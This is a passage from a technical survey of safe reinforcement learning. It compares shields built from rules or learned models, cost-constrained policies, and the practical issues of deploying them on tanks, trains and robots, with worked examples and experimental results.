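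On the large map, an agent whose critic had trained beforehand had almost no violations. When the critic learned during the task, the agent had 83% fewer violations than a Lagrangian agent with the same options. The agent with a one-step logic shield also had few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal. On the small map, all the methods learned to reach it, and option shielding reduced violations as follows:

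| Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained during the task |
|---|---|---|
| One-step logic shield | 98% | 75% |
| Lagrangian method with options | 99% | 80% |
| Penalty in the reward, with options | 99% | 79% |

Many accidents can remain even after the reported percentage reductions. In tuning runs on the large map, the chosen Lagrangian agent had 773 violations, and an 83% reduction from that would leave about 130. The paper's counts also exclude any violations that occurred while the critic trained beforehand.

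Poor tuning doesn't fully explain the Lagrangian results. Ascari and colleagues tried 16 settings on the large map, and the strictest ones brought violations down to about 200, but the agent then never reached the goal. But the two methods differ in information as well as mechanism. The shield's sensors show which neighbouring cells are dangerous before the agent moves, whereas the Lagrangian agent sees only its position and whether it is school time, and learns about a danger by running into it. The one-step shield has the same sensors and rules but no options, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon either.

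Rules have another advantage over failure labels. If the program gives an action a safety probability of 0, the critic's target is 0 whatever happens next, so in principle the agent could stop just before taking the action and still learn that it is unsafe.

### What each method would need for the tank

| Method | What a person supplies | Data needed before protection starts |
|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | A signal that separates failed episodes from successful ones | 1,000 unprotected episodes by default, some of which end in a violation |
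| Recovery RL | A label for every failure state | Recordings that include violations, perhaps from a small test tank |
| Probabilistic logic shield | Rules for the chance of an overflow in the next second, and a reliable level gauge | None from the tank, unless the gauge is a neural network that needs training |
| Probabilistic option shielding | The same rules and gauge, and a list of options | None for one-step rules; the critic has to observe the options before it can judge them |

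The rule-based shields still encode some knowledge of the dynamics. Someone has to know how fast water flows in to write the rule that opening the valve at 98 litres causes an overflow with probability 0.1. The program for the ghost task specifies where ghosts can move, and the one for LogiCity specifies which cell each action leads to. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the detectors also needed 2,000 to 3,000 labelled images per task before the agent's training began. Even so, these methods require less knowledge than a full transition model does.

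## Shields built on a model learned from data

Crash labels and one-step rules describe little of how one state leads to the next. A shield can also learn these transitions from data and use the learned model in place of a designer's. Like any learner that starts without knowledge, such a shield has difficulty with untried actions. Allowing them risks accidents, but the shield gets no data about actions it blocks.

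### Learning an automaton from traces

Waga and colleagues call their method dynamic shielding. It builds the abstraction for a safety game while the agent trains:

1. **Record.** The algorithm stores each episode as a *trace*, which for the tank is a list of valve commands, flows and readings.
2. **Build a tree.** Each node of the tree stands for one history. Traces that begin in the same way share their first nodes.
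3. **Merge nodes.** Two nodes are *compatible* if merging them never produces two different readings for the same continuation. Merging turns the tree into an automaton that also makes predictions about histories that never occurred.
4. **Solve the game.** The algorithm combines this automaton with the safety specification and computes the permitted actions as it would for a known model.
5. **Repeat.** It rebuilds the automaton and the shield regularly as new traces arrive.

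Merging allows the shield to refuse an action that the agent has never tried in the current situation. Because the automaton contains transitions, the shield can also refuse an action several steps before the violation, whereas ADVICE's labels mark only the last action as unsafe.

The standard merging algorithm merges two nodes unless the data contradict the merge. A small dataset contains few contradictions, so the algorithm merges too many nodes. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if they share a long enough continuation in the data. They also change the game so that untried actions count as safe.

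### How a wrong merge misleads the shield

In a small example, a tank starts with 1 litre and is full at 3. Opening the valve for a second adds 1 litre, and closing it leaves the level unchanged. The agent has produced three traces. "Open, open" ended in an overflow, and "close" and "open, close" were both safe.

| History | True level | What the traces show about opening next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 litre | Safe |
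| Open | 2 litres | Overflow |
| Close | 1 litre | Nothing |
| Open, close | 2 litres | Nothing |

The last two histories have no continuation, so the standard algorithm may merge them with either of the others. If it merges "close" with "open", the shield forbids opening at 1 litre, even though opening would be harmless there. If it merges "open, close" with the start, the shield permits opening at 2 litres and the tank overflows.

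When the shield approves an unsafe action, the resulting accident provides the data to correct the error. Here, the overflow adds a trace that contradicts the merge, so the next automaton can't contain that merge. A needless refusal may last much longer, because the agent can't try the blocked action and show that it is safe.

In this example, the stricter merging rule of Waga and colleagues blocks both merges, since neither history has a continuation to compare. The agent may then open the valve after "close", which the shield had needlessly refused. But because an untried action counts as safe, the shield still lets the agent open the valve after "open, close", which causes the overflow.

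Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned automaton gives the same readings as the real system for every sequence of moves. They argue that the automaton will reach this match in the limit if the agent eventually explores every permitted action and its episodes are long enough to reach every state. The theorem puts no bound on the violations before then. The method also assumes that the system always responds the same way to the same action and observed move of the environment, so they removed all other randomness from their test tasks.

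They trained 30 agents with each method on each of seven simulated tasks. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with violations on all seven. Compared with no shield, it reduced the number of these episodes by about 77% in a car race, but by only 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot.

Another method, safe padding, also learns a model but doesn't merge states. It had more than three times as many violations as dynamic shielding in the car race. Waga and colleagues say this is because safe padding rarely applies what it learned in one state to another and often finds no safe action, in which case the agent explores as if it had no shield.

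Dynamic shielding also produced the highest return on five of the seven tasks. In the grid world, however, the final policy earned a return of 0.07 and was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 0.37 and 80% without a shield. Waga and colleagues think the shield had generalised too far and blocked useful exploration, as the first wrong merge does in the tiny tank.

### Simulating futures with a neural network

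An automaton needs a small set of distinct readings. Approximate model-based shielding, which Goodall and Belardinelli introduced in 2023, replaces the automaton with a neural network. According to *RECREG*, the network in this family of methods learns a compressed version of the state and how it changes, and the shield checks an action by simulating its consequences. Goodall notes that shields with learned models often lack strict guarantees, although some theory exists.

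Sampling is one obstacle. If K simulated futures all turn out safe, the model's risk is below ε with confidence 1 − δ provided that

$$K\ge\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}+1.$$

Each check needs about 460 sampled futures to give 99% confidence that the risk is below 1%. For a risk below 0.001%, the formula gives about 460,000 (Goodall gives 46,000, which appears to be a slip). Sampling more futures also can't correct a network that predicts them wrongly.

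### From transition counts to a worst-case shield

When the states are few enough to list, the designer can calculate how wrong the learned probabilities might be. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) turn counts from the data into ranges of probabilities, then build a shield for the worst probabilities in those ranges.

Suppose the only unknown in the tank is the probability that an open valve adds 2 litres in a second instead of 1. If this happens in 10 of 100 trials, the estimate is 0.1, but other probabilities could easily have produced the same count. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives a range of plausible values. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the probability that would give a 2.5% chance of 10 or fewer 2-litre outcomes, and its lower end is the probability that would give a 2.5% chance of 10 or more. Here the interval runs from 0.049 to 0.176.

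Opening the valve for three seconds when the tank holds 95 litres causes an overflow if at least two of those seconds add 2 litres. If each second adds 2 litres with probability p, the risk of overflow is 3p² − 2p³.

| Data | Interval for p | Risk at the estimate | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 0.028 | 0.040 |

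An agent with a remaining risk budget of 0.05 could open the valve under a shield that uses only the estimate, no matter how few trials produced it. The worst-case shield allows this only after the larger set of trials.

In a larger model, all the intervals must be correct at the same time, so the designer must divide the 5% chance of error among them. With 200 uncertain transitions, the upper end of the interval for a transition observed 10 times in 100 tries rises from 0.176 to about 0.25, and the worst-case risk rises from 8% to 16%.

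The shield extends the risk budgets of the group's 2025 method. With x again standing for the agent's action probabilities and α for the budgets it announces, the shield now accepts a choice if

$$\sum_a x_a\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\alpha(s')\le q,$$

where 𝒫(s, a) contains all the transition probabilities that fit the intervals and q is the current budget. Each α must be at least the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from that state under the worst of those probabilities.

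If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals and the calculated worst-case risk at the start is within the limit, the shield is *sound*, meaning that every policy that follows it keeps the probability of a violation within the limit. This guarantee has the same confidence as the intervals and holds from the first step of training under the shield.

If the worst-case risks are exact, the shield is *optimal* for the learned ranges, meaning that for any policy that is safe under every probability in the ranges, the shield lets the agent follow one that earns at least as much. If the risks are approximate, the loss of reward is bounded as long as the starting risk is strictly below the limit. For the real environment, the bound also includes the gap between the ranges and the true probabilities, so the bound shrinks as data accumulate.

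When the shield uses a simplified model, optimality also requires each history in that model to correspond to only one real history. Otherwise, the best safe policy might depend on details that the model leaves out, and the shield couldn't confirm that the policy is safe.

Counts can't prove that a transition is impossible. After 1,000 trials without a leak, the 95% confidence interval still includes a leak probability of 0.0037. The designer must either list the possible transitions in advance or supply a minimum probability for any transition that can happen. If that minimum is 0.01, the learner can rule out further transitions once the lower confidence bounds on the observed transitions' probabilities add up to more than 0.99.

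Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state–action pair. The worst-case shields met the safety requirement at every sample size where the method could build one. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals too wide to build any shield. Shields built on plain estimates often missed the requirement with small and moderate samples, although their agents frequently earned more reward.

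This is direct evidence that a shield with an estimated model can fail even when its calculations are correct. It is weaker evidence that the worst-case shields met their exact limits, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so a single failure gives a failure rate of 6.7%.

The samples came from a simulator that can start in any state. On a real tank, collecting 1,000 samples of opening the valve at 99 litres would cause 1,000 overflows. The guarantee doesn't cover data collection.

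### Estimating probabilities while the agent learns

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) have the agent collect this data itself, starting each episode from the normal initial state. The designer lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The agent counts how often each transition occurs, and every 1,000 episodes the algorithm updates its probability estimates and computes a new shield.

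By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose probability is within 0.01 of the highest. At the start, this second rule applies nearly everywhere, because without data almost every action looks unsafe.

Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the probabilities:

- A *point estimate* uses the observed frequencies, smoothed so that a few observations don't count for too much.
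- *PAC intervals* (probably approximately correct) contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. They need the most data.
- *Linearly updating intervals* start from an initial range and narrow it with each observation. They are the default.

A shield can use either kind of interval *robustly* (the default), by taking the worst probabilities in it, or *optimistically*, by taking the best.

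Linearly updating intervals narrow quickly, which makes the shield less restrictive but removes the statistical guarantee. Suppose the initial range for the 2-litre inflow is 0.05 to 0.95 and carries the weight of 10 observations. After 100 such inflows in 1,000 trials, the new range runs from

$$\frac{10\times0.05+100}{10+1000}\approx0.100\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{10\times0.95+100}{10+1000}\approx0.108.$$

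The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data is more than four times as wide. If the true probability is 0.1, the count varies so much between sets of 1,000 trials that the narrower interval would contain the true probability only about a third of the time.

The five test tasks include avoiding another aircraft, walking round a predator (an antlion), and visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. In most of them, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents whose shield had the true probabilities, and generally fewer than unshielded agents. In the gravity task, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 3.9% with the adaptive shield and 4.5% with the true-probability shield. But the adaptive shield restricted the agent more, and the agent's return was 8.3, compared with 19.9 with the true-probability shield.

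Each update changes which actions the agent may take, so its policy has to adapt. The first update had the largest effect and temporarily reduced the reward in three tasks. Brorholt and colleagues also varied the interval between updates. The table gives the final policy's return and its share of unsafe episodes, averaged over 100 runs.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Gravity well |
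|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.9, 12.9% | −10.7, 9.7% | −2.3, 0% |
| 1,000 | 14.9, 8.3% | 5.3, 4.5% | 8.3, 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.7, 7.0% | 6.1, 4.0% | 12.9, 8.2% |

Frequent updates made the aircraft and antlion policies less safe and the gravity policy safer, so no schedule was best throughout.

In the aircraft task, the default policy exceeded a risk of 5% even though the shield assumed the worst case. Suppose one route has a measured risk between 6% and 10%, and the agent has hardly tried a second route, whose true risk is 1%. The interval for the second route might run from 0 to 60%. A shield that compares worst cases keeps the agent on the first route, so the agent never measures the second. Brorholt and colleagues observed this effect and found that an optimistic shield let the agent explore more states.

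Their main remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps, when it picks at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids. When they restricted these random steps to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped discovering anything new, and in the antlion and gravity tasks it missed better routes. But at the default 5% rate, the agent takes about five random actions without protection in a 100-step episode, so the shield's threshold doesn't limit the risk during training.

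### Predicting continuous states with error bounds

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that predicts a value together with a standard deviation, which is small near recorded data and large far from it. Goodall uses one for each state variable to extend model predictive shielding to machines with unknown dynamics. Before the machine carries out an action, the shield takes these steps:

1. It starts from the sensor reading and the known sensor noise.
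2. It predicts the state after the proposed action, and then after each of up to N steps of the fallback policy. Each prediction has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the uncertainty in every direction.
3. It surrounds each prediction with an ellipsoid of states x that satisfy (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ z².
4. It permits the action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside a set that the fallback never leaves. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

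The number z depends on the risk ε_t that the designer accepts at step t. If ε_t is 0.00001, z is about 4.26. Suppose a train has 250 m of track left and the model predicts that it will stop after 200 m. If the standard deviation is 15 m early in training, the shield has to allow for 264 m, so it brakes the train at once. If more data reduces the standard deviation to 5 m, the shield allows for 221 m and permits the action.

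The step risks again add up to a limit for the whole run, so a run of 1,000 steps with ε_t = 0.0001 is safe with probability at least 0.90. This bound depends on several assumptions:

- The designer supplies a linear fallback policy and a set that it never leaves despite disturbances and noise, and the machine starts in that set.
- The dynamics are smooth, and the disturbances have known limits.
- The model's errors stay in proportion to the uncertainty it reports. If this holds with probability 1 − δ, so does the guarantee.
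- A Gaussian describes the predicted states well enough, even several steps ahead.

The formula for z also applies to only one limit at one step. A state usually has several limits and the prediction covers many steps, so the chance of breaking at least one limit at some step can exceed ε_t.

Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks: two with a pole on a cart, one with a car in a valley, four with obstacles, two with speed limits on a road, and one with the Hopper robot. The baselines were CPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO, and the original and dynamic versions of model predictive shielding. The table gives the return and the probability of a safe episode at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

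| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Dynamic model predictive shielding | CPO | PPO, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the cart with the pole upright | 30.7, 1.00 | 65.1, 1.00 | 152.0, 0.98 | 171.0, 0.81 |
| Car in a valley | 91.3, 1.00 | 81.2, 1.00 | −30.4, 0.995 | 73.2, 0.88 |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9, 1.00 | 20.2, 1.00 | 15.3, 0.94 | 34.2, 0.00 |
| Hopper | 1,000, 1.00 | 1,000, 1.00 | 1,005, 0.98 | 624, 0.00 |

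The Gaussian-process shield was perfectly safe at the end of training on all ten tasks. On seven of them, it also had or tied for the highest return among the perfectly safe methods. The cost-constrained learners were given neither a fallback nor a safe set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shielding. The model predictive shields were given exact dynamics, and Goodall removed disturbances and sensor noise for them because they can't handle either.

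The final figures leave out the violations that occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty matched its errors. The theorem doesn't rule out these violations because it assumes a model that is already well calibrated.

On the Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy contributed nothing to the return of 1,000, which is the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall concludes that performance depends critically on the fallback and on the size of its safe set. The designer needs some knowledge of the dynamics to find these. For the Hopper, the fallback came from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, so the environment was not entirely unknown to the designer.

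### Learning the fallback too

*RECREG* (2026) does not require a ready-made fallback. It trains one policy for reward and another to minimise the probability of ever breaking the specification. The shield permits an action if taking it and then switching to the second policy keeps this probability below the threshold for the current step.

Recovery RL also learns its fallback, but its critic discounts future failures. *RECREG* gives every violation the same weight no matter when it happens, so the value it learns is the actual probability of a violation.

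The specification can be any safety rule that a finite automaton can monitor. This covers every safety rule in LTL and some that LTL can't express, such as "the valve may close only on even-numbered seconds". The state includes the automaton's memory, so both policies can depend on past events.

The method has three modes. With the true transition probabilities, it guarantees safety from the start of training. With a model estimated from data, it checks each action over a limited number of steps and gives a statistical guarantee. Without a model, it learns the risk directly and guarantees only that the estimates converge. The shield's safety theorem requires a correct check of whether an action is safe enough, which an untrained fallback or critic can't provide. *RECREG* reports fewer violations than similar methods in environments that need neural networks, but the guarantee for this version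 again depends on a correctly calibrated model.

### Dividing a continuous space into regions

Like Goodall, Reed and Lahijanian learn continuous dynamics, but they compute the shield in advance and don't need a fallback for checking each action. They use *deep kernel learning*, in which a neural network transforms the state before a Gaussian process makes its prediction. The transformation can make predictions more accurate while allowing an explicit error bound.

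They then divide the state space into regions and calculate a range for the probability of moving from each region to every other one. The result is an interval model like the one built from counts, and the algorithm removes every action whose risk exceeds the limit under the worst probabilities in those ranges.

These ranges cover the error in the learned model, random noise, and the loss of detail within each region. Even a perfect model would leave the loss of detail. For example, if an open valve always adds exactly 1.5 litres a second and each region covers 1 litre, a tank holding between 95 and 96 litres will hold between 96.5 and 97.5 a second later. Its exact starting level determines whether it ends up in the 96–97 region or the 97–98 region, so the probability range for each is 0 to 1. With half-litre regions, a tank in the 95–95.5 region always moves to the 96.5–97 region. Smaller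 regions give tighter ranges but increase the number of states, and the increase multiplies with every state variable. Reed and Lahijanian tested the method on systems that include a simulated spacecraft with six state variables.

The guarantee can hold for an unlimited time, but only if the noise has a known limit. If the noise could be arbitrarily large, the system would eventually leave any bounded safe region. The designer must also supply a limit on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be. If this limit is too low, the error bounds are too narrow and the shield may permit unsafe actions. The method also needs samples of the system's behaviour before the shield exists, and the guarantee doesn't cover harm done while collecting them.

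The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Knowledge supplied | Violations while learning | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic shielding | A specification and a small set of readings and observable environment moves | Fewer than without a shield, but sometimes thousands of episodes | The learned automaton matches the real system |
| Worst-case shield from counts | The states, and either the possible transitions or their minimum probability | Within the limit under the shield; sampling needs a simulator | The true probabilities lie in the intervals |
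| Adaptive probabilistic shield | The states and possible transitions | Often close to a shield with the true probabilities; some random steps have no protection | PAC intervals cover the true model; the default has no finite-data guarantee |
| Gaussian-process shield | A fallback, its safe set, and limits on noise and disturbances | Some before the model is calibrated | A valid fallback and a calibrated, nearly Gaussian model |
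| *RECREG* | A specification, and the true probabilities in the exact mode only | Within the limit in the exact mode; possible in the others while estimates are poor | The risk check is correct |
| Deep kernel learning with intervals | A specification, a noise limit and a limit on irregularity | Depends on how the designer collects the data | Both limits are correct |

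## What it takes to deploy each method

In most of the experiments above, the simulator provided the shield with the exact state and paused until the shield responded. On a physical machine, the controller has only sensor readings, and a train keeps moving while a program checks whether it may accelerate.

### Writing the model and computing the shield

TempestPy, the shielding software by Pranger and Könighofer, gives a good idea of which steps a program can take over. It is a Python library built on Tempest, an older tool that runs from the command line. Tempest produced a table of permitted actions, and users had to write their own code to connect it to a learning algorithm. With TempestPy, protecting the hot-water tank would take five steps:

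1. **Write the model.** A file in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, lists the variables that matter for safety (the water level, the valve's position and its holding time) and the probability of each change.
2. **State the property and threshold.** The query `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` asks for the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The designer also chooses a threshold, such as 0.05.
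3. **Compute the risks.** The software calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. The designer can then try several thresholds without repeating the calculation.
4. **Translate the observations.** A short Python function turns each observation into values for the model's variables.
5. **Wrap the environment.** One wrapper adds a pre-shield, and another adds a post-shield.

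TempestPy does the third and fifth steps, and a person does the rest. Writing the model is the hardest part, because the person must know PRISM, which many reinforcement learning practitioners don't, and must decide which features of the environment to leave out. TempestPy can write the model only for MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that comes with it and doesn't need a translation function either. A designer with a real tank has to write both the model and the translation function.

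If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield offers the least risky ones. This keeps the machine running, but the threshold no longer limits the risk. The software should record every such event and alert someone.

Model size is another obstacle. TempestPy stores every state of the model individually, so it can handle only small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer don't report model sizes or computing times for their examples. The tank has 594 safe combinations of level, valve position and holding time. Three linked tanks would have about 210 million, and four about 125 billion. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

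For continuous dynamics, the designer has to write equations and proofs instead of a list of transitions, and needs to understand both the physics and the proof software. One of the train specifications by Feng and colleagues has eleven sections.

### Why wrong perception defeats a correct shield

A shield checks the state that the translation function reports, which may differ from the machine's actual state. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks at 90 litres. Opening the valve at 90 litres is safe, so the shield permits "open", and it keeps doing so because the reading never changes. With maximum inflow and no outflow, the tank overflows five seconds later.

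The shield may not detect the fault. The worst-case model allows the level to stay the same while the valve is open, so a reading that stays at 90 is consistent with the model. The designer would need a second gauge, or an alarm that goes off when the reading stays constant for suspiciously long.

Small error rates also add up. If a vision system misses one obstacle in a hundred, and every miss leads to a collision, a worst-case shield that depends on it has a 1% chance of failing at each obstacle. After 100 obstacles, the chance of at least one collision is

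$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63,$$

provided the errors are independent. The shield's calculated risk is zero throughout.

The safety theorem of Feng and colleagues holds only if the real train matches the model and the sensor errors follow the specified noise distribution. Proof software can't establish either condition for a physical train, so engineers have to test the brakes and sensors and repeat the tests as parts wear.

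### Checking actions in time

A shield that stores its results in a table can look up an answer quickly, but a shield for continuous inputs may have to evaluate many formulas before each action. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this computational overhead and found a way to reduce it.

Researchers trained more than 250 agents on each of two tasks. In Particle World, an agent moves across a plane to a target while avoiding obstacles. In Mapless Navigation, a robot uses local sensors to find its way through an unknown arena. The five best Particle World agents had no collisions in 100 random trials each. Formal verification, which checks a network's output over whole ranges of inputs, still found inputs for which each of the five would act unsafely.

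A shield prevented these failures, but it replaced only about 8% of the agents' actions on average. For most decisions, the check changed nothing. The method of Corsi and colleagues therefore runs the shield only where the policy might need it:

1. A sampling program divides the space of possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't.
2. A verification program tries to prove that the policy acts safely throughout each region that looks safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
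3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which Particle World had about 60,000 on average, so that checking whether an input lies in one of them takes less time. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in an unsafe region.

The table gives the range over five policies for each task. Computing times are multiples of the time the policy needs without a shield.

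| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Computing time, verification-guided shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of steps on which the guided shield runs | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Computing time saved | 41% to 65% | 21% to 71% |

Only the Particle World results have a formal guarantee. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verification step to save time, so a region that looked safe in sampling could still contain an unsafe input.

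In Particle World, computing the shield took 2.7 seconds, whereas verification took about two hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. The proof covers only the verified network. If the agent keeps learning, its weights change and the proof no longer applies, so the method suits a finished policy better than one in training.

The savings in processor time and energy are also averages, while a real-time controller has to meet its deadline at every step. Suppose a policy needs 0.5 milliseconds per decision and the full shield raises this to 17.5. A machine that needs a command every 10 milliseconds can't use that shield. The guided version might bring the average below 10, but each step on which the shield runs would still take about 17.5 milliseconds, so the controller would miss its deadline on the steps where the policy may be unsafe.

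### Deploying a cost-constrained policy

After training, a cost-constrained policy runs as a single neural network and needs no translation function or action checks. Most of the work comes earlier, usually in a simulator. The simulator contains an explicit model of the machine, even if the learning algorithm never reads it, so someone still has to build a model for a "model-free" method.

**Defining the costs.** A cost is useful if the simulator can calculate it and the real machine can measure it. In *SPiDR* (2025), a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever any joint enters the outermost quarter of its range. The legs can hit each other before a joint reaches its limit, which may damage the robot or make it fall. The researchers chose this cost partly because the robot measures its joint positions reliably. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative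 Robots* (2025) gives an arm a cost of 1 if its body collides. It also draws a box around the tool and records a violation if any corner of the box comes too close to an obstacle.

A cost budget expressed as a physical limit is easier to set than a penalty weight because it has units. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes DeCap, a method for making humanoid robots walk smoothly. The designers measured how fast a robot's joints turned under an ordinary policy. They set the leg limits near the observed range, so that the robot could still react quickly, and the arm limits towards the low end of the arms' range. The limits are 10 radians per second for the leg joints and 1.5 for the arm joints. The designers still chose these numbers by hand, and other hardware may need different ones.

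*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) limits the probability that Bolt, a two-legged robot, violates a constraint at each step. This limit is easy to explain, but it doesn't distinguish slight violations from severe ones.

DeCap ends training episodes early at random, with a probability that rises once a joint passes 70% of its limit and again if the joint exceeds the limit. The robot loses all later reward when an episode ends, so it learns to stay below its limits by a margin. The threshold has to be tuned. When it was set to 50%, training collapsed and the robot violated its limits more often.

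Training with constraints can make a policy violate limits much less often. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a policy trained without soft constraints exceeded the knee-torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the policy trained with them. The constrained policy violated no hard constraint in 5,000 evaluation episodes on simple terrain.

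To deploy a policy trained with cost constraints, engineers copy its network to the machine. They can keep measuring the cost, but measuring it doesn't stop an unsafe action. If a walking robot that was never trained on slippery ground steps onto ice, the policy may choose a dangerous movement, and nothing in the method will block it. An emergency stop could, but it would be acting as a simple shield.

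The two methods also require different work when the system changes after deployment. Suppose the owner of the hot-water tank installs a pump that delivers 3 litres a second instead of 2. The designer of a worst-case shield changes one number and recomputes the shield. For a cost-constrained policy, the engineers have to update the simulator, retrain the policy and repeat the tests.

### When the simulator differs from the machine

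A policy that meets its budget in simulation may exceed it on the real machine. Engineers often try to prevent this with *domain randomisation*, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, weight or motor strength. In *SPiDR*'s physical tests, policies trained this way met their budgets in simulation but clearly exceeded them on a remote-controlled race car and the Go1.

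Averaging is part of the reason. A policy can be safe on average across the simulated versions and still be unsafe in the one that most resembles the real machine. The *SPiDR* method therefore adds a cost wherever the simulators disagree about what will happen next:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

Here c is the ordinary cost, v is the variance of the predicted next states, summed over all state variables, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose four simulators predict that a car will be 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 metres along the track, and they agree on everything else. The variance is 0.02, so with λ = 45, a value used for the race car, the penalty adds 0.9 to the step's cost even if no simulated car hits anything. The policy therefore learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome is uncertain.

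The paper proves that the real cost stays within budget if the penalty is large enough to cover the difference between simulation and reality. Disagreement among simulators is only an indirect measure of that difference. If none of them includes ice, their predictions for icy conditions may match and still be wrong. But the method can tolerate some shared errors. In a separate simulated test, the training model left out tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour, and the policy still met its budget in a more realistic simulator that included them.

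Two simpler remedies failed. Training the simulated race car with a much wider range of throttle strengths didn't make it safe in the realistic simulator. Training with a stricter cost budget reduced the cost on the real car, but not by enough. Even a training budget of zero failed, because the learning algorithm couldn't find a policy that met it.

The right λ depends on the real machine. The recommended procedure is to start with a high value, test the policy on the machine, and lower λ until the measured cost is close to the budget. This makes the early tests the most cautious, but the engineers must be able to run several policies on the hardware.

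Another approach is to test a policy trained in simulation before allowing it into normal use. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) shows why the number of episodes this test needs depends on the simulator's accuracy. The policy's margin below the real budget is at least the real budget minus the simulated budget, the sim-to-real gap and an allowance for costs after the test's time limit. With a real budget of 25, a simulated budget of 15, a gap of 4 and an allowance of 1, the margin is at least 5. If the gap is 8, the guaranteed margin is only 1. The number of episodes needed to confirm a margin typically grows with the inverse of its square, so confirming a margin of 1 could take 25 times as many episodes as confirming a margin of 5. The paper's experiments used simulators for both the training environment and the "real" one.

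### Tests on physical machines

Legged robots provide much of the recent physical evidence for cost-constrained learning. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) extends it to a robot bicycle that drives, balances and jumps. All its controllers are learned policies, and their constraints represent the limits of the hardware. The following tests compared methods on the same machine:

| Machine | Trials | Constrained method | Comparison | Source |
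|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled race car | 5 | Within the cost budget | Domain randomisation exceeded the budget | *SPiDR* |
| Unitree Go1, four legs | 10 per policy | Within the budget, with no falls | Domain randomisation exceeded the budget; a method called RAMU followed its commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest | *SPiDR* |
| Unitree G1, humanoid | 3 on each of 5 terrains | Lowest average shaking on every terrain | An older constrained method and a policy with smoothness rewards both shook more | *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* |

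The comparison is weak evidence against RAMU, because RAMU trained in only one version of the simulator and used its default settings.

The humanoid walked on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes while an operator gave commands with a joystick. In another test, it carried 1.2 kilograms in one hand. The operator had to intervene to keep the robot stable under a baseline policy but never under DeCap. On gravel, the differences in shaking were small compared with the variation between measurements.

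A few trials can't establish a low failure rate. If a robot completes ten independent trials without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After 5,000 episodes without a failure, the corresponding limit is 0.06%, but only for the conditions in those episodes. The costs in these tests are also mostly meant to prevent damage to the robot and jerky movement, so a policy that keeps the robot's joints within range may still walk it into a person.

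Shields have also been tested on physical robots, as in Recovery RL, described above, which used a learned shield and fallback to avoid obstacles. *CarryOn* (2026) adds a geometric shield to policies for robot arms. On LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark, one robot-arm policy still had violations in 52.6% of episodes after training on 19,664 safe demonstrations. With a different policy, OpenVLA-OFT, the shield reduced violations to 17.2% of episodes, compared with 42.0% under VLSA, another safety method.

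The shielded OpenVLA-OFT policy completed its task without a violation in only 14.8% of episodes. In another 68%, the arm avoided violations but didn't finish the task. A buyer who saw only the violation rate would be misled about how useful the robot was.

*CarryOn* also describes a test on a real robot. The policy learned to move a carrot with no obstacles present, and the researchers then put an obstacle in its way. This is a good test of a shield because the policy has never encountered an obstacle and can avoid it only with the shield's help or by luck.

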